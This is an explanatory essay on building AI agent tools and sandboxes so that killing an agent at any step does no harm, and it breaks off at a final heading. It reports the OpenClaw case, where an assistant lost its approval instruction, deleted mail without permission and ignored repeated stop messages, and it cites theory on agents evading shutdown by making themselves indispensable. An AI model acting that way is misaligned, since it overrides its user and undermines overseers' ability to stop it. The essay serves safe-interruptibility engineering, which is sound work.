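# Designing AI agent tools so that a hard kill at any step does no harm

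## What a hard kill stops and what it leaves behind

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. The model produces only text. A program around it, called the harness, reads that text, carries out the actions it specifies (such as editing a file, charging a card or sending a message), returns the results to the model and repeats until the task is over. Sometimes a person or a monitoring system has to end a run early. The bluntest way is a hard kill, which ends the agent's process at once, with no warning and no chance to clean up. A hard kill does not undo the agent's effects, meaning the changes it has already made outside its own memory, and it leaves any unfinished change incomplete. Tool designers try to make a hard kill harmless at every kill point, meaning any moment in a run when the kill could happen, including the middle of a tool call.

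In February 2026 Summer Yue, whom Krebs on Security (2026) identifies as director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, had to kill an AI assistant called OpenClaw. It had sorted a test inbox well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. She then gave it her real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and to wait for her approval. The real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which a harness replaces older conversation with a summary to fit the model's context limit, and the summary left out her instruction. The agent began trashing mail in bulk. A screenshot of the chat, which Willison (2026) posted with her account, shows her typing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while the commands kept running. IBTimes UK's *Meta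 AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes her as saying that she ran to the computer and "killed all the processes on the host", which finally stopped the agent. The kill prevented it from moving more mail but did not restore the hundreds of messages it had already trashed or archived.

### The path of one tool call

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) tests agents on a small office task in which they create a customer record, set the customer's status to active, and send exactly one welcome message.

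The model usually runs on its provider's computers. It outputs a tool call, which names a tool and gives the details it needs. Here the call is "create a customer record", with a name and an address. The harness receives the call as text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) treats the model's reply as a request that the harness may refuse. The harness therefore first checks whether its rules allow the call or whether a person must approve it. A well-designed harness also logs the call before anything runs.

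The harness then passes the call to a tool server, a small program that communicates with one particular system. (For simple tools, the harness may instead edit files with its own code or run a shell command directly.) Under the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, the harness can launch the tool server as a subprocess on the same machine or connect over the web to one that somebody else runs. The tool server turns the call into a request to the service, in this case the customer database. The service makes the change and sends a reply back through the tool server to the harness, which stores it and includes it in the next request to the model. The model then produces the next call, which is to set the status to active.

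A tool call makes a change in one place, and the response reporting it has to reach another. Mansoor and colleagues write *S* for the state of the world before a call, *S′* for the state after it and *r* for the response, and they call a tool atomic if *r* always reports the step from *S* to *S′* faithfully. Many real services don't meet this standard even without a kill, because networks time out and compound operations fail halfway. A hard kill is the worst case, because *S′* may already hold when nothing is left to receive *r*.

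Suppose the kill happens during that first call. If it comes before the harness passes the call on, nothing in the world has changed, although the log may already list the call. If it comes just after the tool server sends its request, the customer record may or may not be created. If it comes after the service replies but before the harness stores the reply, the record exists but the log has no result for the call. Nobody can tell from the log alone which of these happened. Joshi's own harness, Crewroom, labels such a call "outcome unknown" when it restarts, even if the call never began, and he lists that as a fault he has yet to fix.

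### Which parts die

The harness is the only part that a hard kill of the agent is sure to stop. Its working memory is lost, except for what it had written to the log. The model runs on the provider's machines, which may keep generating a reply, but the reply is harmless without a harness to act on it. The service also keeps running, because it belongs to somebody else, and it will normally finish a request it has accepted even after the harness that sent it has been killed.

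Killing the harness may or may not stop the tool server. A tool that runs inside the harness stops with it. A tool that runs as its own process on the same machine may keep running, because on Unix-like systems killing a process does not by itself kill the processes it has started. In Joshi's tests of Crewroom, the running command died with the harness's engine in three kills out of three. In other harnesses, he saw a tool's process keep running after a crash and complete a call that the harness had already reported as unknown or interrupted. Joshi is one builder who tested mostly his own software over a handful of runs, so his results show that both outcomes happen but are weak evidence of how often. Switching off the whole machine stops every process on it, but not processes running elsewhere.

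The official rule for how tool servers reached over the web should treat a dropped connection changed in 2026. When a process dies, the operating system closes its network connections, so the tool server can usually detect that the harness has gone. The November revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) told servers not to treat a dropped connection as a cancellation. Clients were supposed to cancel by sending an explicit notice, which a dead client cannot do. Under the July revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), closing the response stream of a web request does cancel it. A tool server connected through standard input and output on the same machine still depends on the explicit notice. If the harness's machine loses power, the connection may go quiet with no closing signal.

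The newer rule helps because the cancellation reaches the tool server. But if the server has already forwarded the request to a bank or mail provider, someone has to cancel it there too, and many requests can't be cancelled.

### Asking an agent to stop

Most software also offers a graceful stop, in which the operator asks the process to end and the process runs its own clean-up code. It finishes or abandons the current call, releases its locks, saves its records and exits. *AgentEvolver* (2026) describes a system of cooperating agents that have a separate "stopping" state between running and exited. The stop is cooperative as long as execution stays inside the agent's loop. If the clean-up misses a shutdown deadline, the runtime keeps the outstanding processes and their errors visible to the operator.

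A design should not rely on any of this, because a graceful stop needs a working agent. Clean-up code doesn't run if the process hangs or the machine fails. The third difficulty is specific to agents, and I suspect it matters most in practice. The operator may be stopping the agent because its actions have gone wrong, and giving it thirty seconds to tidy up leaves it with access to the tools for that long. Yue's three messages were requests for a graceful stop, but they were text for the model to act on, and the model was in the middle of doing what she had told it not to do.

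A graceful stop can appear to work while the command keeps running. Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command in Crewroom's one-shot mode, where the harness does a single job and exits. The harness immediately recorded the command as "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and completed its side effect. After about 30 seconds, the harness exited with a success code. The same thing happened in all three trials. In his tests, killing the engine did stop the command.

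Graceful stops are still useful because they often leave less to clean up, and an operator who trusts the agent and has a minute to spare should use one. But tools that are safe under a hard kill are also safe when a graceful stop fails halfway, and the reverse is not true.

### Where the idea comes from

*Crash-Only Software* (Candea and Fox, 2003) set out the engineering half of the idea, proposing internet systems that stop only by crashing and start only by recovering. Each component has an external off switch that runs none of the component's code and works even if the component misbehaves. Their example is `kill -9`, the Unix command for a hard kill. Candea and Fox argued that software has to be ready for crashes anyway, since no one can build a system that never crashes, and that once it is ready, a separate clean shutdown mostly just saves time. In an informal comparison, though,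 Windows XP took 61 seconds to restart cleanly and 48 seconds to restart after a crash, with no important data lost. Their design includes keeping lasting state in dedicated stores, giving every interaction a timeout, and making resources expire unless renewed. They limited it to systems inside one data centre and under one administration, where a designer can impose such rules on every component. The design does not fully carry over to AI agents, mainly because their tools reach payment providers and mail servers that the agent's builder does not control.

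The other half comes from AI safety, where the demand is that people can stop an agent at any time. OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* has a section on interruptibility, and the European Union's AI Act refers to a halt in a "safe state". *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard mechanisms by which authorised overseers can safely stop a single action or a whole run. It adds two requirements that a plain kill does not meet: a reliable record of every sub-process that the agent has started or handed to other agents, and a safe way to resume if the stop was a mistake. It also suggests that automated overseers may need the power to stop agents, because they can react faster than people. An automated overseer may well stop an agent without knowing which operations are in progress, so the tools have to make the stop safe. Safe stops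 also matter for human operators, who will hesitate to kill an agent if they expect that to leave a mess.

### What stays behind

The leftovers of a kill are of several kinds, and a single kill can produce more than one of them.

- A half-written object. An invoice row exists, but its amount is missing. Mansoor and colleagues built a second test task around this fault, and their checks compare the fields, because a check that only looked for the row would pass. Files can suffer in the same way. Candea and Fox describe Unix file systems that held some updates in memory for speed; a crash left the disk inconsistent, and in some cases no repair was possible.

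- A finished action whose next step never comes. The customer's status is active, and no welcome message goes out. Every call that ran has succeeded, so no service reports an error. Yue's inbox mostly belongs here: the agent had finished trashing hundreds of messages, and the kill cut the series short. Better individual tools only go so far against this, since the agent also needs a plan that it can break off at any step.

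- A request still on its way. The harness dies just after a payment request has left, and the provider charges the card a second later. This is a late commit, and anyone who checks the account in between will see no charge and may wrongly conclude that none is coming.

- A lock or a hold. A second agent cannot edit a file because the dead one still has it locked. Joshi describes lock files that contain the owner's process number and start time, so that a newcomer can work out that the owner is gone and take over, though two newcomers may race to do so. He also found a bad moment in Crewroom: a kill that landed after a one-shot run had taken its lock, and before it had installed the code that handles stop signals, left both the lock and a running command behind. Outside the computer the equivalent is a hotel room that the agent has reserved and will now neither confirm nor release.

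- A running process or server. The agent rented a cloud machine to run some tests, and the machine keeps running and the bill keeps growing. The process left over may also be another agent. *AgentEvolver* records which agent owns which, partly so that a branch of the work does not carry on silently after its coordinator has declared the job complete.

- A scheduled job. The agent set up a weekly email to customers, and it goes out every Monday. Some agents can even schedule themselves: in *Springdrift* (2026) the agent creates its own reminders, recurring tasks and future work sessions, up to a default limit of 20 unprompted cycles an hour. The timers there run inside the agent's own runtime, so killing the runtime silences them at least until a restart. A job that an agent has placed with the operating system or a cloud scheduler fires on time whether the agent is alive or dead.

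Access can outlive an agent too. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) calls termination "nontrivial" partly because an agent may have delegated tokens, which let a program act on someone's behalf, to other programs. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a user preference for removing the agent's access, integrations, scheduled jobs and entry points once it has completed its task. A killed agent never completes its task, so the clean-up needs a different trigger and something other than the agent to carry it out. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* assigns the clean-up to the layer that runs the agents. If a tool call can't be cancelled, that layer should record actions that would offset it, or a limited plan for repair, so that somebody can deal with the effect later.

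## How to test whether every stopping point is harmless

Testing for harmlessness requires an exact definition, which depends on the task, a length of time *T* and a limit on harm *L*. The agent is killed at some moment and never restarted, while the rest of the world carries on for the time *T*. Any call in flight at the kill may still succeed, fail or stop halfway. The task is harmless at every kill point if the harm *h*(*k*, *o*, *t*) stays below *L* for every kill point *k*, every possible outcome *o* of the calls in flight, and every moment *t* from the kill until *T* has passed.

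Harmlessness at every stopping point is a worst-case condition, so a design that loses a customer's money in one kill out of a thousand fails even if it does well on average. Temporary harm also counts, so a design fails if a kill leaves a customer without service for a week, even if the service comes back.

The test environment has to keep running after the kill because what the agent leaves behind can change. A hotel may release an unconfirmed room, while a rented machine keeps adding charges until somebody switches it off. A write that is applied late can change the outcome within a second. In *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) replayed fixed tool calls against a local service that acknowledged a write and applied it up to a quarter of a second later. In all 150 trials with a delay, the score at the end of the run differed from the score after the write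 had settled. They chose the delays themselves, so the result shows how the error arises but not how common it is.

How long *T* should be depends on how soon a person checks after a kill. If someone reliably checks every kill within an hour, an hour may be enough. If an automated monitor kills agents at night and nobody looks until a customer complains, *T* should cover at least one full cycle of every bill and timer the agent could leave running.

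### A plan change in five calls

Suppose an agent moves a customer from an 80-dollar monthly plan to a 120-dollar one. It makes five calls, one at a time: create the new subscription, charge the first 120 dollars, cancel the old subscription, update the customer record, and send a confirmation email. The billing provider renews every live subscription automatically, so only the first payment needs a call. The old plan is due to renew tomorrow.

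A clean kill happens between calls, when nothing is in progress. It can leave the world in any of six states, four of them intermediate. The table shows what happens to each state over three months if nobody acts.

| Calls finished | What exists after the kill | Customer pays in three months | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Old plan only | $240 | Nothing, though she lacks the plan she asked for |
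| 1 | Both plans, first payment for the new one missing | $480 | She pays for two plans from the second month |
| 2 | Both plans, first payment made | $600 | She pays for two plans from tomorrow |
| 3 | New plan only, record shows the old one | $360 | Software that reads the record may lock the features she pays for |
| 4 | New plan only, correct record, no email | $360 | She sees a charge that nobody has explained |
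| 5 | New plan only, correct record, email sent | $360 | Nothing |

In the second and third rows, the harm appears only after the kill. At that moment the customer has lost no money and can use either plan, but three months later she has paid 120 dollars too much in one case and 240 in the other, since the new plan alone would have cost her 360. With a limit of 20 dollars over three months, the task fails at both points. It also fails after the third call if the company's website uses the customer record to decide which features to unlock, because she then pays an extra 40 dollars a month for nothing. If only the email is missing, the task probably passes.

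The order of the calls also matters. An agent that cancelled the old plan first, and was killed before starting the new one, could leave the customer with no service, which for many products is worse than a double bill.

### Harmless, complete, restored, consistent

Harmless is different from complete, restored or consistent. A task is complete when it has achieved its goal, which in the example happens only after the fifth call. The world is restored when it is back as it was before the task began, and consistent when the records agree with one another and satisfy the rules of the systems that hold them.

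Consistency is the easiest of these to mistake for safety. After the second call, the billing system holds two valid subscriptions and one valid payment. Automatic checks would find no error, yet this is the most expensive state in the table. After the third call, the customer record doesn't match the billing system, but if the company uses that record only for a newsletter, the mismatch does almost no damage. The state after the fourth call is neither complete nor restored, but most customers could tolerate it.

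A test that requires every interrupted task to be either completed or undone is therefore stricter than necessary, and sometimes impossible to pass, because nobody can unsend an email. Checking only for consistency is not enough, though, because a design that charges people twice can still pass.

### Harm compared with what

Whether a kill did harm depends on the baseline it is compared with. That baseline could be the world as it would be after the same length of time if the task had never started, or as it would be if the agent had been allowed to finish.

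If the agent never starts, the customer pays 240 dollars over three months and keeps the old plan. A kill before the first call leaves her in the same position, so it does no harm. Compared with finishing the task, the same kill leaves her without the plan she wanted. If that loss counted as harm, a kill could be harmless only if the task was useless. The finished task is also a poor standard when the agent has gone wrong, since an inbox agent that finishes deleting everything does more damage than one killed halfway.

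When designing tools, it is therefore better to compare a killed run with one that never started than with one that finished. The comparison with finishing still matters to an operator deciding whether to kill the agent, who has to weigh what it would go on to do. The never-started baseline also has to include what people would have done without the agent. If the customer would have changed the plan herself that afternoon but left it to the agent instead, the delay is a harm caused by starting the run.

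Theorists of human control have a condition of the same kind. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask when a person stays in control of an AI system that she can tell to shut down. They set three conditions. The system must shut down when told to. It must make sure that the person is vigilant, meaning that she asks for shutdown whenever continuing would leave her worse off in expectation. And it must be cautious, which they define as

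E[*U*<sub>*S*=0</sub>] ≥ 0,

where *U* is the person's utility and *S* = 0 means that the system and any agents it has created have shut down. In words, shutting the system down must not leave her below a neutral level on average.

Carey and Everitt require caution because obedience alone is not enough. An obedient agent could still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, since a sensible person will not press a switch that hurts her. An agent that cancelled the customer's old plan first and then delayed the new one would be indispensable in this way. A weaker property called non-obstruction requires only that letting the system run is at least as good as shutting it down. They point out that non-obstruction does not require caution, so an indispensable agent can satisfy it.

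A designer can set the neutral level at the never-started world. Caution differs from the definition above mainly because it limits average harm, while a test of every kill point limits the worst case. Caution also depends on what the person really values, which nobody can write down in full. Carey and Everitt suggest approximating it by favouring actions with small or reversible effects. For a plan change, dollars and days without service are a workable measure. The measure is harder to choose for a system that runs an electricity network, which is their example of a system that may be dangerous to switch off directly. Every kill may do harm there until something else can take over the network.

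### What a survivor can learn from the log

After a kill, a person or program has to work out what happened from the log. If the harness logs each call before sending it and makes one call at a time, a task of five calls can leave the log in eleven possible states. In six of them, the log shows zero to five calls, each with its result. In the other five, the last call has no result, so its outcome is uncertain. In general, a task of *n* calls gives 2*n* + 1 possible states.

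After the harness logs a call, a kill can come before it sends the request, before the service acts, before the reply arrives, or before the harness saves the reply. Those four points in each of the five calls, plus the six clean kills, make 26 kill points, but the survivor can use the log to distinguish only eleven situations.

Suppose the log shows that the charge started but doesn't record a result. The customer may have paid 120 dollars or nothing. If the surviving process repeats the charge, she may pay 240 dollars. If it treats the charge as complete, the company may never collect the money. Checking the payment provider's records usually settles the question, unless the charge commits just after the check.

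If a harness logs only results, the five doubtful situations look exactly like clean ones, and whatever resumes the task has no reason to check. Parallel calls also multiply the situations to test. Five independent calls, each unstarted, in doubt or finished, give 3<sup>5</sup> = 243 situations, so making calls one at a time is a simple way to keep a task testable.

The log may also lack useful information about an object that exists. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives the example of an agent that asks a cloud provider for a new credential, intending to record its identifier and then revoke the old one. The provider creates the credential, but the agent fails before recording the identifier. If the operator restores the agent to an earlier saved state, it requests and receives a second new credential. If nobody restarts the agent, the old and new credentials both stay valid, but the agent's records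 identify only the old one. A test of harmlessness therefore has to inspect the services as well as the agent's records.

### What has to outlive the agent

A hard kill stops everything inside the agent, so whatever commits a change, undoes it or makes it expire after the kill must run separately from the agent.

In the plan change, double billing happens because only the agent had the instruction to end the old plan. Suppose the first call also tells the billing provider to end the old plan when the first payment for the new one arrives, and to drop the new plan if no payment arrives within a day. The provider applies this rule even if the agent is no longer running, so a kill at the first gap leaves the customer with only the old plan, and a kill at the second leaves her with only the new one.

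Even a clean-up program on another machine can fail if it depends on something that went down with the agent. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) describes one of her own systems in which a failed read caused the software to mark a whole unit of work as closed, including a change it had never made. The watchdog meant to catch such errors relied on the same store of records and also went silent. If an agent may misbehave before the kill, the clean-up program also needs permissions that the agent cannot revoke.

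An agent that takes over after a crash needs records as well as permissions. In a demonstration in *LogAct* (2026), one agent crashed while computing checksums, short codes that reveal whether data has changed, for a set of folders. A second agent read the first agent's log, found 1,184 lines in the output file and finished the remaining 816 folders. Computing a checksum twice does no harm, however, so repeating a finished folder would have mattered less than repeating a payment.

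### How living agents cope with a lost reply

The most detailed measurements so far concern faults that the agent survives. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, built a benchmark of 36 workflows in eight areas, including payments, databases and messaging, and kept 12 of them for the main test. They distinguish five execution boundaries where a fault can strike:

- before the service starts the change
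- during the change
- after the change, before the reply reaches the agent
- after the reply arrives, before the agent's side saves it
- during an undo

The main study covers only the third of these boundaries, the lost reply. The simulated service makes the change, and the benchmark then drops the service's reply.

Each trial was a pair of runs from the same random seed, one with the fault and one without. Recovery meant reaching the goal without making any change twice. The researchers measured it only in pairs where the fault-free run succeeded, so that an agent's inability to do the task wasn't counted as a failure to recover. Across 2,880 pairs, 83.5% of the fault-free runs succeeded, and in those pairs the agents recovered from the fault only 46.7% of the time. With naive retry, which repeats a failed call up to three times, 53.3% of trials produced a duplicate, such as a second charge.

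The main study used Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B, which are very small models by current standards. In a follow-up with two newer commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2, naive retry led to recovery in 21.5% of the pairs that counted, compared with 42.8% for the small models. All the services were mock-ups and the main test had only 12 tasks, so the exact percentages may not carry over to real deployments.

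Recovery depended heavily on when the fault occurred. Sah and colleagues tested faults before, during and after the change in four workflows that could be interrupted halfway, using the commercial models. Naive retry recovered in 77.2% of cases when the fault came before the change, in none when it came during the change, and in 43.1% when it came afterwards. A method that checked the state of the service before retrying recovered in 76.9%, 25.9% and 75.0% of cases, respectively. For faults during the change, checking helped in only one workflow, a cloud deployment where the agent could see the new service. In another, the version-control program Git had left behind a lock file that the method had no way to remove. An agent may need both to see the damage and to have a permitted way to repair it.

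The researchers also tried idempotency keys, labels that let a service recognise a repeated request. The keys initially raised recovery only modestly because the services in just three of the twelve workflows supported them. When the researchers added support to the services in all twelve and reran the same commercial models, recovery rose from 33.2% to 97.2%, with no duplicates in 960 pairs. The remaining 21 failures came from errors at the model provider or unusable model output.

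These results are limited evidence about hard kills because every agent stayed alive to receive an error and try again. Sah and colleagues did not test the case closest to a hard kill, a crash after the reply arrives but before the agent's side saves it, because their test harness could not reproduce it faithfully. In the lost-reply trials, the service had already made the change once when the fault occurred, and every duplicate came from a later retry. A permanently killed agent would not have retried, so it would have left one charge and perhaps some unfinished steps. The benchmark would score those unfinished steps as a failure even if they harmed nobody.

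### Killing the agent on purpose

Jarmak killed a software pipeline after it had asked a code host to merge a change but before it had recorded the result. When an unprotected version restarted, it requested the merge again and reported success. A guarded version had recorded the planned merge before requesting it. After the same kill, it made no second request, marked the job as failed and alerted a person. Testing the unprotected version is important because if it also passes, the kill is probably happening at the wrong point.

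Making the kill land at the intended step takes some engineering. *Revision-Consistent Code Context for Agents That Edit Their Environment* (2026) tests a tool server that keeps an index of source code. The test program pauses the server at one of five set boundaries in an update, waits for a signal that the server has reached it, and sends a hard kill. It does this 30 times at each boundary in each of two code projects, for 300 trials in total. A trial passes only if the restarted server gives the complete new answer and matches an index built from scratch.

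The tester also needs evidence from outside the system that crashed. The crash tests in *Agent libOS* (2026) use a separate record of the requests that the outside service received. To pass, the service must have received the request at most once after a restart, and the system must flag any call whose outcome is unknown. All six cases passed. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) reports a successful recovery from a kill while a worker was waiting for a reply, but notes that this does not test a crash during an action that affects an outside system.

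All of these tests restart the agent or give its work to a replacement, and then judge the recovery. No published test seems to kill an agent permanently, wait for the effects of its actions to play out, and score the remaining harm. Casheekar and Tangirala come closest. Their tool calls end, and nobody resumes them while the delayed write settles, but they do not kill a process, and they score whether the write succeeded rather than the remaining harm. They also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent benchmarks and found that six did not report what happens to unfinished work before scoring.

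The missing test would take fairly little work for the plan change. There are 26 kill points, and at five of them the harness has sent the request but the service has not yet acted, so the tester has to try both outcomes, one where the service goes on to act and one where it doesn't. That makes 31 runs if calls never stop halfway, and more if they can. The tester needs test copies of the billing and mail services with a clock that can jump forward three months. Each run would be compared with one in which the agent never starts, and the harm would be the difference between the two in the services' own records. The plain five-call version should fail when killed after the first call and when killed after the second, so the test is broken if that version passes.

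Test runs must not affect one another. When Casheekar and Tangirala let consecutive runs share a service, the first run's write changed the second run's result in 150 of 200 pairs. With separate storage or a verified reset, that number fell to zero. If a tester resets the billing system before a late charge from a killed run arrives, that charge could show up in the next trial.

The clean-up program needs the same kill tests as the agent, because it can be killed too. *Checking Retry Transparency in Agent Tools* (2026) warns that even if a tool is safe to repeat on its own, the recovery procedure around it can lose a confirmed update or expose a half-undone file. Each test also needs repeating, because one successful recovery doesn't guarantee another. Jarmak cites experiments by Vogel and colleagues on data-processing systems, in which the effect of a failure changed from one injected failure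 to the next.

A sweep of this kind tests one sequence of calls, and a language model may produce a different one next time, such as cancelling the old plan first or checking the balance halfway through. The tester can repeat the sweep over many recorded runs to cover more of the possible sequences, but not all of them. For a routine plan change, it is safer to have the tools enforce the order, so that the agent can carry out only the sequence the tester checked.

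## Staging changes in a sandbox and committing them at the end

When a task only edits files, staging the changes removes nearly every point where a kill would be dangerous. The agent works in a private copy, and a separate step, the commit, applies its changes to the real files. A kill before the commit loses only the agent's work, but a kill during the commit can still do damage, and how much depends on how the commit is built.

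### How copy-on-write works

Copying a whole disk for every task would be slow, so staging systems usually rely on copy-on-write, which copies a file only when the agent first changes it. The system puts an empty private layer over the real files and gives the agent a merged view of the two.

- When the agent reads a file it hasn't changed, the contents come from the real file.
- When it opens a file for writing, the system copies that file into the private layer. The write changes only the copy, and later reads return the copy.
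- When it creates a file, the file exists only in the private layer.
- When it deletes a file, the system adds a marker to the private layer that hides the real file. The real file stays where it is.

The agent sees only the merged view, so its commands behave as if the changes were real. A compiler, for example, uses the edited source code. Programs outside the sandbox still read the old files. After a hard kill, the private layer stays on disk without affecting anything outside the sandbox until someone commits or deletes it. A command that outlives the agent may keep writing, but only to the private layer.

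*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a Linux filesystem that stages an agent's changes in this way. The paper starts from 290 public reports of agents misusing files. Of the incidents and demonstrated attacks among these, 42% did harm outside the project the agent was working on. A sandbox that stages only the project directory would miss that harm, whereas YoloFS covers the whole filesystem.

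Their worked example starts with a real directory `a` that contains the files `x`, `y` and `z`. The agent makes six system calls, which are requests from a program to the operating system.

| System call | What the private layer holds | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty `a/x` | An empty private file in place of `a/x` | `a/x` (empty), `a/y`, `a/z` |
| 2. Write to `a/x` | New contents in that private file | `a/x` (new), `a/y`, `a/z` |
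| 3. Delete `a/y` | A marker that hides `a/y` | `a/x` (new), `a/z` |
| 4. Rename `a/x` to `a/y` | The private file, now at `a/y`, and a marker that hides `a/x` | `a/y` (new), `a/z` |
| 5. Create directory `c` | A new private directory | `a/y` (new), `a/z`, `c` (empty) |
| 6. Rename `a` to `c/b` | A note that `c/b` stands for the real `a`, and a marker that hides `a` | `c/b/y` (new), `c/b/z` |

After each of these calls, the real directory still contains `x`, `y` and `z` with their original contents. Without staging, a kill after the first call would leave `x` empty, and a kill after the third would also lose `y`.

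YoloFS also keeps the overhead of staging low. In the sixth call, it renames the directory by recording where the contents really are, without copying them. OverlayFS, the standard layered filesystem in Linux, copies a file in full when a program renames it, which is slow for large files.

YoloFS can also preserve the agent's work after a crash. It keeps the staged copies on disk along with a journal, a running list of changes such as "delete `a/y`". When someone next mounts the filesystem, a command-line tool replays the journal to rebuild the staged view. The user can then review what the killed agent did and decide whether to keep any of it.

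### Who is allowed to commit

An agent on YoloFS cannot commit or abort its own changes. The Linux kernel rejects either request if it comes from inside the staged view. The user reviews the changes from outside the view and then commits them.

This rule prevents an agent that has gone wrong from committing its work to the real files in the seconds before a hard kill. It also bans aborting, so the agent cannot erase the evidence. The agent may return to an earlier snapshot to correct a mistake, but the changes it abandons stay in the journal, where the user can inspect them.

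Zhong and colleagues tested the design on 11 tasks in which a routine command secretly did damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, received a list of changed files after each command. It noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks but accepted the changes in the other three, including a deployment script's deletion of the source directory. All the changes were still staged, so a user could have rejected them. But the test projects were only 10 to 41 lines long, and a user reviewing thousands of changed files could easily approve a harmful change.

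### Branches, checkpoints, shadows and supervisors

Some agents try several solutions at once and keep one that works. Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Fork, Explore, Commit*, give each attempt its own private layer, or branch, over the same starting files. Their filesystem, BranchFS, looks for a file in the current branch, then in its parent branch, and so on down to the real files. BranchFS keeps the first branch to commit and invalidates the others, because they started from files that are now out of date. Wang and Zheng also propose a system call that would end every process in a branch when the branch commits or aborts, but they have not built it.

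Restoring only the files can leave a running program's memory inconsistent with them. A Python session, for instance, may still hold the contents of a file that the rollback removed. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) therefore saves files and process memory together. At each checkpoint, it freezes the current private layer and adds a new one on top. It also duplicates the agent's process, keeps the duplicate frozen as a restore point, and writes a copy of the memory to disk as a fallback. Most of this happens while the agent waits for the model to reply. An operator can then resume a stopped run from its last good step instead of starting again.

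*Aegis OS* (Zhao, 2026) clones the project into a shadow workspace, records how the files looked at the start, and merges the agent's changes into the real files at the end. The agent requests each commit, and a person either approves it individually or gives standing approval for a set period, such as an hour. Standing approval reduces interruptions but weakens the protection when a kill comes late, because an agent that goes wrong during that period can commit its changes before anyone stops it. *Aegis OS* limits this risk by requiring separate approval for files that run automatically, such as build scripts.

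All of these need some setup on the machine, and many developers cannot change the operating system they work on. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents a sandbox that is meant for developers' own computers and needs no administrator rights. A supervisor process intercepts each command's file operations and redirects the writes to a private directory. When the command exits, Sandlock commits the changes, discards them or keeps them for inspection, depending on the policy.

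A sandbox that commits on exit is risky if it treats a kill as an ordinary exit, because it would commit half-finished work to the real files. The Sandlock paper does not cover that case. The Python library for BranchFS is safer by default because it commits a branch only if the attempt succeeds and aborts it otherwise.

The builders' own measurements suggest that staging costs little time.

| System | Measured cost | What it does not capture |
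|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | Reads and writes within 2% of the ordinary filesystem; 3.5 extra seconds to commit over 100,000 files | Anything outside the filesystem |
| BranchFS | Under 0.35 ms to create a branch; 0.3 ms to commit 1 KB, 2.1 ms to commit 1 MB | Network traffic, messages between processes, devices, and files reached through some links that lead out of the branch |
| DeltaBox | 10.83 ms per checkpoint, during the model's reply; 1.86 ms to restore | Files outside the task's repository, and remote effects |
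| Aegis OS | 6.3 ms (macOS) or 15.6 ms (Linux, btrfs) to clone 1,000 files; 0.42 ms to commit | Requests to approved websites, and tools that bypass it |
| Sandlock | About 5 ms to start; no separate figure for staging or committing | Network effects |

These figures come from different machines and workloads, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Outside tests can also give worse results. When Zhong and colleagues ran BranchFS on a build of the Linux kernel, it added more than two minutes to a 20-second build, and a bug stopped it from going further. In Zhao's own comparison, the ordinary Linux copy command cloned the same 1,000 files on btrfs in 9.9 ms, faster than Aegis OS, because the command also shares unchanged data instead of duplicating it.

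Even so, Wang and Zheng estimate that a model usually takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds to reply. Saving a few milliseconds per step doesn't justify letting an agent edit real files directly.

### A kill in the middle of the commit

Suppose an online shop stores its prices in dollars and an agent has to convert them to cents. The job requires changes to three files: the price list, the checkout program and the invoice program. The agent finishes all three in its private layer, the tests pass, and the user approves. The simplest commit copies the new files over the old ones, one after another.

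If the commit stops after the first copy, the price list shows a 12-dollar item as 1200, in cents, but the old checkout program reads that as dollars and charges the customer 1,200 dollars. If the commit stops after the second copy, the customer pays the right amount, but the invoice shows 1,200 dollars. Changing the order doesn't help, because the new checkout program would read the old price of 12 as cents and charge the customer 12 cents.

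Each file in this mixture of old and new files is complete and valid, so a check for damaged files would find nothing wrong. A commit can also stop halfway through writing a file. Writing each new file under a temporary name and then renaming it prevents half-written files but not the mixture.

In a one-hour run with a 3.5-second commit, a kill at a random moment has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of hitting the commit. But harmlessness depends on the worst kill point, and here a kill at that point overcharges customers a hundredfold.

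One remedy is an atomic switch, which makes all the changes visible in a single step. The shop keeps each version of its files in a separate directory, and a link called `current` points to the one in use. To commit, a program writes all three new files to a new directory, makes sure they have reached the disk, and then replaces the link. Unix-like systems can replace a link by renaming a new one over it, and other programs see either the old link or the new one. A kill before the rename leaves the three old files in use, a kill after it leaves the three new ones in use, and the worst leftover in either case is an unused directory.

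The switch works only if every program opens the files through the link. A program that has already loaded the old price list may keep using it until restarted, so the shop may need to restart its checkout and invoice programs together.

Where a switch is impractical, the committing program can keep a journal of intended steps. It saves the new contents and a full list of the replacements to disk, marks the list as ready, and only then changes the real files. If the program is killed before it marks the list, recovery discards the list and the old files are intact. If it is killed afterward, recovery carries out the whole list from the beginning. Databases have long used this method, called write-ahead logging.

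Unlike a switch, a journal needs some program to run the recovery after a hard kill. Until that happens, the mixture of old and new files stays in place and the shop goes on overcharging. Like any other clean-up after a hard kill, the recovery has to run separately from the agent, preferably before any other program reads the files.

The listed steps must also be safe to repeat. "Replace the price list with saved copy 7" is safe because it gives the same result every time, but "Swap files `a` and `b`" is not, because a second swap undoes the first.

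### What happens if the committer dies

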